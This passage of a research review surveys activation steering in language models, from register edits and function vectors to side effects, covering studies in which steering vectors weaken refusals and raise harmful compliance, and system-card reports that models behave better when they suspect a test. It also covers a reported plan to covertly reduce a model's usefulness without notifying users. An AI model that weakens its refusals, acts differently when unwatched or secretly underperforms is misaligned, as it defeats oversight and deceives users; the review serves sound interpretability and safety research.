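- Unit 2 computes h₂ − 0.5.
- Unit 3 computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄.

A positive total means class A. Each class has two natural activations, and the mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
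|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B activation, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B activation, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering moves both class B activations into class A. It moves the first by activating unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations. The second moves through unit 1, which also responds to a natural member of class A. Anyone who checked only the answers would count both as successes.

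A silent pathway can also change the model's behaviour in some contexts but not others. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, whose score is unit 3's output plus a number that depends on the context, minus 1. When the context number is 0, the first steered activation still gives class A. When it is 0.9, the same activation gives class C, which none of the natural activations would give in that context. Tests of a steering vector can miss this kind of failure because they can't cover every context.

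One safeguard they suggest is to move the steered activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class A activations. In the example, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Unit 3 is then inactive, but so are the other units, and the total is 0. The network therefore doesn't assign the average class A activation to class A. Weighted averages can also be unnatural. Those of the seven weekday activations fill the inside of the ring, so this safeguard would leave every point on the straight path from Monday to Thursday unchanged.

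Their main remedy is for interventions that someone trains. The method they start from, distributed alignment search, learns to rotate activation space so that one block of entries holds a chosen variable, then swaps that block between two inputs. They add the penalty

½‖ĥ − h\*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h\*)

where ĥ is the activation after the swap and h\* is the average of natural activations that have the variable values the swap should produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of the intervention.

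In an artificial task with ten classes, training the rotation with the penalty alone, applied only to the blocks that hold variables, reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. Divergence here is the average distance the altered activations would have to move for their distribution to match the natural one. Accuracy stayed above 99%, and the swaps worked better on classes left out of training. But the penalty reduces harmless as well as harmful divergence, and a small divergence can still activate a silent pathway. The penalty's target is also an average, which carries the same risk as the average of class A.

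### Small changes with specific effects

Some interventions change behaviour with only a slight shift in activation. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They computed a mean-difference vector from the 25 most confident and 25 least confident trials, scaled it to 6% or 15% of the activation's length, and added it to the activation. These shifts are modest for the field. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply feature values by up to 15.

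When Kumaran and colleagues added the vector at the line break just after the answer, the stated confidence changed in the intended direction, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Adding it at the next token had no effect. To check whether their interventions had disturbed the model too much, they compared activations before and after each one. The cosine similarity was always above 0.99, and the ratio of lengths was between 0.91 and 1.10. They concluded that the changes stayed within the variation between ordinary trials.

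On both measures, the weaker vector kept activations within the usual range of ordinary trials. At the line break, ordinary trials mostly had cosine similarities of 0.998 or more with one another, and activations steered with the weaker vector had a similarity of 0.999 with the originals. The stronger vector gave similarities of 0.992 and 0.994, which are outside that range. It turned the activation by up to 7 degrees, while ordinary trials rarely differ by more than 4.

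Passing this check is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the activations have so much in common. Suppose the weekday ring has a third coordinate that is always 30. The points on the ring then have cosine similarities of at least 0.997 with each other. The centre of the ring, (0, 0, 30), has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with each point, and its length differs from theirs by less than 0.1%. The centre would pass the check, although no day lies near it. In one of their own experiments, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activation with an average over confident and unconfident trials. This average also had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the originals, but they point out that it doesn't represent medium confidence and only removes information.

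The contrast between neighbouring tokens is more convincing. In another experiment, they hid the answer from the model by replacing the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages, then restored the original activation at a single position. This recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence at the line break but none (−1.4%) at the next token. Hiding the answer had shifted the activations at the two positions by similar amounts, so a general disturbance can't explain the difference.

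They also replaced the activation at the line break with one from a different question. The model had computed the new activation itself at the same layer and position, so it was natural. Activations from low-confidence trials lowered the model's confidence on high-confidence trials, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between trials with similar confidence had much less effect. Controlling a specific behaviour therefore doesn't require an unnatural activation. However, the surrounding tokens still came from the original question, and the model may never have processed that combination before.

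## Changing an answer and changing what the model computes from

When Kumaran and colleagues swapped activations between questions, Gemma's stated confidence moved in the expected direction. The output would look the same whether the swap changed a stored estimate of confidence that later layers retrieved or made certain words more likely by some other route.

Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 5, and the next instruction is to add 2. An experimenter edits an activation and the model answers 10 instead of 7. The edit may have changed the stored total from 5 to 8, or it may just have pushed the model towards answering "10". The experimenter can test this by changing the next instruction to subtract 2. A model working from 8 should then answer 6, while a push towards "10" would still give 10. So an edit has changed what the model computes from only if the answer changes with the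 next operation as the task's rules require.

### Following the letter or the meaning

Most steering experiments have no next operation to vary, but an experimenter can vary how the model has to express its answer. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built mean-difference vectors from NormBank, a collection of situations in which some behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. When they computed the vectors, A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector meant to move the model from "taboo" to "expected" should now shift it toward whichever letter stands for "expected". If the vector mainly encodes letters, it will still shift the model from A toward C.

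With the original letters, the vectors raised the target's score relative to its rival's by 4.63, averaged over four models. After reassignment, they still raised the old letter's score relative to its old rival's by 3.00 to 4.13, while the gain for the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. A component with only 15.4% of the vectors' squared length retained 96.3% of the letter effect, and removing it did not make the vectors follow the meaning any better.

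On Social Chemistry 101, a set of everyday actions labelled bad, ok or good, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter. The choice of layer may partly explain the difference from NormBank. Gao and colleagues added the Social Chemistry vectors at middle layers and the main NormBank vectors about three quarters of the way up the network. NormBank vectors added halfway up followed the meaning slightly more than the letter, and only those added at later layers followed the letter more.

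### A task with a hidden bit

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed a task in which they know what every edit should do. The model reads a starting state and a list of moves, then reports the final state. Each of the eight states has a visible part with four possible values and a hidden bit. The visible part depends only on which moves occur, so a tally is enough to work it out, while the hidden bit also depends on the order of the moves.

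One version of the task follows the multiplication rules of the quaternions, a number system with units i, j and k. The states are 1, i, j, k and their negatives, and each move multiplies the current state from the left by i, j, −i or −j. The sign is the hidden bit, and the rest is the visible part. (The model sees arbitrary letters for the states and moves, so it can't recognise the quaternions.)

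From 1, the move i gives i, and then the move j gives j × i = −k. In the opposite order, the move j gives j, and then the move i gives i × j = k. Both orders end at the same visible part but with opposite hidden bits.

Now suppose the model has written −k, and an experimenter changes the internal value to k without touching the text. The correct next state depends on the next move:

| Next move | From the written state, −k | From the edited state, k |
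|---|---|---|
| i | j | −j |
| j | −i | i |

A model that computes from the edited state should give a minus sign after i and a plus sign after j. An edit that only pushed the output towards a minus sign would produce the correct sign after i but not after j.

The other version follows the symmetries of a square, where doing a quarter turn and then a flip gives a result that differs by a half turn from doing the flip first.

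### Editing the register

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on each version of the task. They used 3,782 sequences of one to six moves, each worded in three ways, and trained the model to write the state after every move before giving the final answer.

In the test, they supplied the correct states up to some point and edited the activation at the token that gives the current hidden bit, at layer 12 of 28. To change state s into s′, which has the same visible part and the opposite hidden bit, they used

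h → h + P(μ(s′) − μ(s))

where μ(s) is the average activation in state s. P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace, which they fitted to differences between states with opposite hidden bits. This makes it a rank-16 edit. In other words, the edit is a mean-difference vector at strength 1, restricted to 16 of the activation's 3,584 dimensions. The arithmetic is the same as in ordinary steering. What differs is the place where the vector goes in and what training has taught the model to do with that token.

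After the edit, the next hidden bit agreed with the edited state in 80% of quaternion tests and 91% of square tests. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in one at right angles to the chosen subspace, produced agreement in about 2% of tests. Replacing the whole activation with the average for the edited state did no better than the restricted edit. One dimension was enough for the full effect in the quaternion version, and two were enough in the square version. Shih and colleagues call this small part of the activation a register, because it stores a value that later computation reads and updates.

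Two controls test whether the edit gives the model a state to compute from or just an answer. One, the move-swap control, keeps the edited state but changes the next move, using pairs of moves that should give opposite hidden bits, like i and j in the example. The model's answers mostly followed the actual move.

The other control tests whether the model copies its answer from the donor run. The list of moves comes before the written states, so an activation from another run might already contain that run's next result. Shih and colleagues took activations from runs that had reached the edited state but had a conflicting next result. In the example, the donor run might be at k with j as its next move, while the receiving run's next move is i. Copying the donor's result would give a plus sign, while applying the receiving run's move would give a minus sign. The model followed the receiving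 run's move in 80% of quaternion tests and 90% of square tests.

The results were even stronger in Mistral 7B, a model from another developer. The table gives agreement as a proportion, and each gap is the proportion of answers that fit the current move minus the proportion that fit the alternative.

| Test | Qwen, quaternion | Qwen, square | Mistral, quaternion | Mistral, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
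| Agreement with the edited state | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Move-swap gap | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Copying gap | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Shih and colleagues also traced how the edited value reaches the next prediction in Qwen. In the quaternion version, they blocked attention from the edited token to the position that predicts the next hidden bit, at layer 22 only, which removed 94% of the effect. In the square version, no single connection accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and blocking four together removed 69% on average. So a value can occupy one or two dimensions even when the computation that uses it is spread over several layers.

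A weakness of the task is that, in both versions, reversing the current hidden bit always reverses the next one, whatever the move. An edit that made the model compute the next state normally and then reverse its sign would therefore also pass the move-swap control. For a single bit, this differs only slightly from changing the value the model computes from. The copying control also makes a special "reverse" signal less likely, because it uses activations from ordinary runs. A stored value with more than two possibilities would be a stricter test.

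Shih and colleagues also let the model write its own states, and kept only runs that were correct up to the edit. This left 46% of quaternion runs and 77% of square runs. The next hidden bit followed the edit in 66% of the remaining quaternion runs and 90% of the remaining square runs, so the quaternion version missed the 70% threshold they had set beforehand. The final answers followed the edit in 72% and 85%, respectively. This is less surprising than agreement on the next state, because by the end the model can read the altered value in its own text.

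### Whether the written states were needed

Shih and colleagues repeated the tests on the original models and on copies fine-tuned on the same moves with only the final state as the target. The original Mistral agreed with the edited state 50% of the time in the quaternion version and 54% in the square version. The fine-tuned copy agreed 51% and 44% of the time, respectively. The original Qwen and its fine-tuned copy also stayed at chance.

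The models that score near 50%, which is chance, don't reliably compute the next hidden bit from either the original or the edited value. Control edits score 2% because the model still computes the next state from the original value, which always gives a different result from the edited value.

All the models had access to the current hidden bit, since the edited token contains it and a linear classifier can read it perfectly in every model. Only the models trained on written states used it. A model has to compute the *next* hidden bit, so how well a classifier can read that bit shows what training added. In the quaternion version, a classifier could read it from Qwen's best layer with 54% accuracy before training, 52% after training on final answers and 97% after training on written states. In the square version, the figures were 75%, 76% and 96%, so training on written states seems to have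 strengthened a signal that was already partly present.

This is good evidence that training on written states produced the register, but weaker evidence that training on final answers produces none. The test edits a written intermediate state, and a model trained only on final answers has never learned to continue from one. Such a model could keep a running state elsewhere while it reads the moves, and this test would miss it.

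Models can also compute from intermediate values that someone has changed in the text itself. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small Qwen model to write out the steps of long multiplication. In 8493 × 7, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, with 2 to carry, and the next is 9 × 7 + 2 = 65. When Zhu and colleagues changed the carry to 4, the model gave 59471 instead of 59451, which is the correct result for the altered carry. The most common failures came from shortcuts, such as copying the other number when multiplying by 1 and ignoring the altered carry.

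Intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out may have much less influence on its answer. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied a method in which a model feeds its own final-layer activations back in as input instead of writing out its reasoning. Swapping written steps between questions cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%, while swapping unwritten steps left it at about 61%. However, the models had learned the method on logic puzzles and were tested on general exam questions, so the unwritten steps may have held little information.

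### Function vectors and the register

Shih and colleagues then asked whether function vectors, which are built from the average outputs of selected attention heads, write to the same register. In the quaternion version, function vectors produced the target next state on 64% of held-out examples, compared with 80% for the register edit. But the vectors were 2.19 times as long as the matching register edits, and their median cosine similarity to those edits was only 0.254. Between 6% and 13% of the vectors' squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. They conclude that the vectors do not write directly to the register, though later layers might convert them into a write to it.

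This conclusion may understate the register's role. The function vector is 2.19 times as long as the register edit and has a cosine similarity of 0.254 with it, so its component along the edit is 2.19 × 0.254 = 0.56 times the edit's length. That is slightly more than half the distance between the averages for the two hidden bits, which could be enough to flip the stored value. A random vector would have only about 0.4% of its squared length in the subspace. The function vectors may work partly by writing to the register, while also making a large unrelated change. Testing them again with the register component removed would help to settle this.

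### Comparing a working vector with the natural activation

Ordinary language tasks have no known update rule, so for these Shih and colleagues tested the weaker idea that a function vector works by recreating the activation the model would reach if its prompt demonstrated the task. If so, transplanting that natural activation should work, and so should the vector when shrunk to the size of the natural difference.

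Qwen2.5 7B's only task was to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B's was to translate English into Spanish. Each of 64 test queries had two prompts, one with ten correct demonstrations and one with the same demonstrations but their answers shuffled. The natural difference is the last-token activation on the correct prompt minus the last-token activation on the shuffled one.

Every intervention started from the shuffled prompt. The score is the average gain in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, as a fraction of a reference gain. The reference gain comes from replacing the last token's activation with its counterpart from the correct prompt at the tested layer and every later layer.

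| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at working size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural difference, enlarged to working size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural difference, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Another task's function vector, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
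| Random vector, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Both predictions failed. The natural activation and the shrunken vector each gave less than 2% of the reference gain. The vectors that worked gave 54% and 82% of that gain, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural difference.

In Llama, only the vector for the right task had a clear positive effect. In Qwen, another task's vector did at least as well as the past-tense vector, so the past-tense vector's success doesn't show that it carries information about the past tense. These results may not reflect a general difference between the models, because the task, layer and relative size of the vector also differed.

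Shih and colleagues also assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. The effect of steering did not reverse when the labels were swapped, which is evidence against the idea that the vectors carry an abstract signal for "the correct answer".

### Why the transplant may have failed

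Comparing the transplant with the reference understates how well the transplant tests for stored information. The reference replaces the activation after the last layer, which directly determines the next token, so it is bound to reproduce the start of the model's answer to the correct prompt, wherever the model stores the task.

The tested layer is a more serious problem. Shih and colleagues added their vectors at layers 7 and 8, but built them from attention heads in layer 13 or later. A natural activation at layer 7 or 8 can't contain the outputs of those heads, because the model hasn't computed them yet. The mismatch between the vector and the natural activation is therefore partly due to how function vectors work, and the vector may still resemble natural activations at later layers. Their subtraction test is compatible with this. When they added a vector and subtracted it again at a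 later layer, its task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted it at layer 22 or later in Qwen, or layer 18 or later in Llama.

A single natural activation can be enough when the layer is better chosen. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, searched for the best layer in three Gemma 3 models and transplanted single activations into prompts with no examples. The transplants carried over the benefit of worked examples on 12 of 14 simple tasks. On the other two, which involved counting colours or fruit in a list, they recovered less than half the accuracy that 32 examples gave. When a prompt called for several different tasks in a row, the transplanted activation usually supported only the first.

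Shih and colleagues' shuffled demonstrations may also have weakened the transplant's effect, since the activations at all the earlier tokens still came from those demonstrations. But when Hendel and colleagues demonstrated one task in the prompt and inserted an activation from another, the model performed the inserted task despite the demonstrations, with 77% accuracy in one pair of tasks and 78% in a second. The choice of layer therefore seems the likelier explanation for the failure, though nobody has repeated Shih and colleagues' comparison at other layers.

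A task may also depend on several components at once. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a model sees two items and must repeat the first or the second, depending on a rule. The researchers copied the natural outputs of 16 of the model's 208 attention heads from a prompt with ten examples into one with none. Accuracy rose from 1% to 56% for one rule and from 8% to 73% for the other, and the model answered the same prompt differently depending on which rule the copied outputs came from. Shih and colleagues accept that their one-layer test can't exclude a state spread over several layers or positions. They also chose settings in which steering worked well, so their results don't show how often effective vectors are this large.

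### Looking for registers without knowing the rule

Shih and colleagues could recognise a register because they knew what it should store and how each move should change it. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) look for reusable control points without specifying the stored value in advance. They save an activation after a passage of text and only then choose a request, such as looking up a relation, reversing it or combining it with another. Two activations count as equivalent if the model responds to all such requests in nearly the same way. Matching the current answer isn't enough, because two program states might return the same value now but different values after the next update.

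They then trained several small networks to compress the activations while preserving these later responses. One design uses a shared code for every operation, and another uses a separate code for each. The other two mix these approaches or spread the information over many components. Each design's score is a description length, which increases with prediction errors and complexity, so lower is better.

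The shared code scored best, with 1.19 on Llama 3 8B and 1.29 on Qwen2.5 1.5B (lower is better). Separate codes came second, with 1.48 and 1.51. All four designs preserved the responses about equally well, so the shared code scored better mainly because it was simpler. This shows that one code is enough to describe the activations, but the model could still use separate ones.

Ma and colleagues' interventions address that question more directly. When they transplanted the shared code from one passage to another, the intended change occurred 91% of the time, and 88% of the values that should have stayed the same did. With separate codes, the figures were 72% and 75%. Blocking the paths that seemed to carry the shared code to later operations removed 75% of the effect, while blocking similar control paths removed 15%.

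They also tested the method on 16 small transformers with known designs, four of each kind, and it identified 14 correctly. It wrongly reported a shared code in one of the 12 networks that lacked one, an error rate of 8.3%, above their 5% limit. That network had separate codes, which is also the closest alternative in both language models. The test included only four networks with separate codes, so the true rate of this error among such networks could be very low or more than half.

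## Side effects and the model's recovery from steering

Even Ma and colleagues' targeted transplants changed some values that should have stayed the same. Such side effects are more likely to occur and go unnoticed when people steer a whole behaviour, because they usually apply the vector throughout a long answer and may check only the trait they wanted.

### Strength and quality

A steering vector has little effect if it is too weak and ruins the text if it is too strong. Strong vectors do this partly because a transformer's layers rescale each activation to a standard length before computing from it. Suppose the activation h and the vector v both have length 1 and are at right angles, and v is added with strength α. After h + αv is rescaled to length 1, the part that comes from h has length 1/√(1 + α²). That is 0.71 at α = 1, 0.32 at α = 3 and 0.20 at α = 5, so stronger steering leaves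 later layers with a weaker signal from the prompt.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure the useful range of steering strengths. The researchers added each of 29 dictionary features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics at factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed little between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the safe range was the same for all 29 features.

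Bas and Novak found that their 50 behaviours responded less uniformly. Coherence and relevance always fell as strength rose, but personality traits and misaligned behaviours faded at lower strengths, while a few formatting habits benefited from stronger steering. Relevance averaged 44 out of 100 for steered answers, compared with about 80 for prompting, which fits the idea that a strong vector outweighs the question's influence on the answer. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steers models towards particular types of question. For two types, the output lost fluency and correct formatting at lower strengths than for the others, possibly because the unsteered models rarely produce them.

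In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured a curve on Qwen3.5-27B using vectors that make the model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the share of 313 such requests that got an answer both harmful and coherent.

| Steering strength | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and coherent | 0.3% | 8.6% | 37.4% | 12.8% | 0% |

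At strength 1, every answer was coherent and only one was harmful. At strength 3, only 63 answers were coherent, but 40 of those were harmful. At strength 5, only four were coherent, and none of those was harmful. The vectors still worked at strength 3 but left less readable text, so the absence of harmful answers at strength 5 does not show that the model had become safe again. AXBENCH guards against this kind of misreading by scoring fluency along with control. The strengths apply only to this set-up, which adds the vectors at 16 layers at once.

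Steering can also lower a model's accuracy. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a description of a behaviour into settings for sparse autoencoder features. They asked two Llama models 171 MMLU questions while steering them towards 14 styles, such as humorous or concise. Accuracy fell from 64% to 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 86% to 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Putting the description in the prompt instead gave accuracies of 66% and 87%, but changed the style less.

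The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the style. In the smaller model, steering towards conciseness left accuracy at 61%, while steering towards an educational tone cut it to 25%, about what guessing among four options would give. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, so some of the loss reflects answers that never reached a conclusion. Auto Steer also sets its parameters automatically, so each result covers only one choice of settings, and weaker steering might have reduced accuracy less.

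In some experiments, steering reduces fluency only slightly. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that average fluency fell from 4.16 to 3.98 on a five-point scale, although combining traits badly damaged coherence in some of Subbiah and colleagues' tests. The damage also depends on the method. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), stronger mean-difference steering sharply reduced fluency, while making the model attend more to an instruction did little damage.

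### Off-target changes

Even within the safe range, steering can change behaviour it was not meant to change. In Anthropic's study, raising a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration itself. Anthropic had chosen the features by the texts in which they are active, which is evidently a poor way to predict the effects of steering with them. Two features for neutrality and multiple perspectives had a welcome broad effect, reducing bias in all nine categories of one test.

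A quality score can miss changes such as longer answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering towards compassion lengthened answers from about 360 to 1,000 tokens at high strength, while steering towards honesty left their length stable. An average can also hide why steering appears to work. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped output in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated output in fine-tuned models.

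Goyal and Daumé propose checking whether steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserves closely related behaviours, and whether those related behaviours still hold when the inputs change. Their example is steering a model to refuse fewer harmless requests, which risks making it refuse fewer harmful ones too. Tests with ordinary requests may not reveal this problem. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering vectors meant to reduce needless refusals, or to produce output in a format such as JSON, made jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) more successful.

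### Emergent misalignment from a steering vector

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on unsafe examples from one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. Cao and colleagues asked whether steering vectors can carry this change into a model without fine-tuning it. They first fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Then they ran the original and the copy on the same requests, without the answers, and computed a vector for each layer ℓ:

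vₗ = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ [h′ₗₜ(xᵢ) − hₗₜ(xᵢ)]

Here h′ and h are the activations of the copy and the original at token t of request xᵢ, and nᵢ is the number of tokens in that request. They added the vectors to the original model at strength 3 in layers 22 to 25 of 64, while it processed the prompt and for the first three steps of generation.

They tested the model on StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, two collections of harmful requests that together cover 16 categories, including disinformation, malware and illegal goods. The table shows the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent.

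| Model | StrongREJECT | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| Original with insecure-code vectors | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 9.9% | 15.0% |
| Original with secure-code vectors | 0% | 0% |

Steering with the insecure-code vectors produced harmful answers in all 16 categories. The same method worked in five other models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Between 11% and 62% of their answers were harmful with steering, compared with at most 4.3% without it.

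The secure-code vectors are an important control because they left nearly all answers coherent, so garbled text does not explain their 0%. But Cao and colleagues did not scale the two sets of vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vectors may simply have pushed the model less. Their main comparison also lacks random vectors of equal length, although they cite earlier work in which random vectors weakened refusal.

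Cao and colleagues conclude that steering causes more severe misalignment than fine-tuning. This is doubtful for Qwen3.5-27B, where the two methods differed by only 3.5 points on StrongREJECT. In a separate comparison of layers, steering with the same strength and layers scored 33.6%, 10 points more than in the main test, so the 3.5-point gap is weak evidence. The gap was much larger in Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 57.5% with steering and 21.7% with fine-tuning.

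"Misalignment" may also be too broad a word for these results. Fine-tuned models with emergent misalignment can give disturbing answers to open-ended questions about power or society while still refusing harmful requests. Both test collections consist only of harmful requests, so the results show that vectors derived from code can weaken refusal on many unrelated subjects, but not that the vectors make a model harmful without being asked.

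### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Models can also undo part of a change while the vector is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 "explain how" questions and added a dictionary vector for an unrelated topic at every generated token. For each vector, they chose a strength at which first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. A judge model then looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

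In one example, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while a vector for body positions was active. It started with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability. The second attempt scored 75, compared with 0 for the first, although it mentioned an irrelevant law of optics.

The 70-billion-parameter model restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 answers. About half of those restarts led to a better answer, so its recovery rate was 3.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered less than 1% of the time. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers.

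McKenzie and colleagues looked for features involved in recovery by comparing the large model's feature activity on matching questions and answers with its activity on shuffled pairs. Twenty-six features differed. Holding these at zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features with similar activity did not reduce recovery. However, roughly half of the 26 were more active on off-topic text and the other half on relevant text. Three quarters of the restarts also remained, so these features are probably only part of the explanation.

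Off-topic text alone can cause a model to restart, even if the model doesn't detect the steering. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening as if it were its own, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% in matching steered runs. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. The active vector therefore makes a successful restart less likely.

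It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterwards. On a separate relevance scale, steered text scored 8.7 with no prefix and 30.4 when it followed a relevant passage written without steering. Text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues infer that relevant context explains only about half of the improvement. But they took the corrections from successful recoveries, which they define as cases where the last attempt scored higher than the first, so the comparison favours the corrections.

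Explicit recovery is too rare to explain many of the steering failures found so far. Even the model that recovered most often did so in fewer than 4% of its answers. Recovery also can't explain the anti-steerable inputs found by Tan and colleagues and by Braun and colleagues, because their tests score a single answer token, so the model can't make a second attempt. Silent recovery, where the model returns to the subject without saying it made a mistake, could be more common, but these counts don't include it.

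When McKenzie and colleagues told the large model to stop and get back on track if it went off topic, its restart rate rose to 31.7% and its recovery rate to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share that succeeded stayed the same.

### Whether steering will stop working

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, argues that models' resistance to steering will grow with their capability. Steering has to be strong enough that the model doesn't recover and weak enough that the model keeps its abilities. If more capable models recover from stronger steering, the lower limit rises, and once it passes the upper limit, no strength works. The post predicts that this will happen soon, partly because models' awareness of being tested grew from a curiosity to a serious problem for evaluators within about two years.

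The post describes an experiment in steering Gemma 3 models to contradict a fact they had learned. It used the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk", in a sentence about the caracara, a kind of falcon, to make the models call the bird an owl. This worked in small models at strengths that left them some ability to answer five Python questions. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On questions about a capital city and a planet, the range of useful strengths also narrowed with size among the three smaller models.

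This is weak evidence for a general decline. The caracara vector contrasts two wrong answers, so there is no particular reason for it to lower the score of the right one. It also comes from activations at the answer word, which Ye and colleagues found to be a worse source than activations from before the answer. The post suggests that larger models may recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy. If so, false facts could be unusually hard to impose while tone or caution remained easy to change. Commenters recommend steering at more layers and using better methods, and one reports that a method that works through the weights showed no clear limit with size up to 12 billion parameters. The post's author replies that safety would then depend on finding a better method for each new generation of models.

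Comparisons between model sizes give conflicting results. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ali and colleagues in which contrastive activation addition became less effective as Llama 2 models grew. In Sprejer and colleagues' tests, however, steering raised the behaviour score by similar amounts in the large and small models (0.48 and 0.56 points) and reduced accuracy less in the large one. Cao and colleagues' vectors also had a larger effect in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model than in the 4-billion-parameter one.

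The main evidence for more capable models comes from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its model releases. Anthropic uses steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage reporting that suppressing that model's representations of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a similar increase, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that, in the same model, vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative emotions reduced them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that steering against awareness of a grader affected how Mythos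 5, the company's most capable model as of June 2026, communicated in coding tasks.

Steering still changes behaviour in models far more capable than Llama 3.3 70B, but it is less clear whether it controls the intended property. In Opus 4.6, steering made the model less likely to mention that it was being tested but had little effect on its unstated awareness of the test. Misuse may have increased because the model no longer suspected a test, or because the vectors had the side effect of making it refuse less.

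Anthropic also planned to use steering in a public product. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the original card as saying that Fable 5 would "limit effectiveness" through methods such as steering vectors when asked for help developing frontier AI models, without notifying the user. After a strong public reaction, Anthropic replaced this within 48 hours with a visible switch to an older model, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The plan suggests that Anthropic expected steering to work on its strongest models, at least for making them less useful. Cao and colleagues' curve shows how easily a strong vector can do that. Making a model less useful requires much less precision than changing one behaviour while leaving the rest intact.

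## How much learning the intervention itself needs

Most of the failures described so far involve vectors computed by averaging activations, without considering the model's output. Training a vector by gradient descent does take the output into account, so it should remove the failures if averaging caused them, but it won't help much if a fixed shift is the wrong kind of change.

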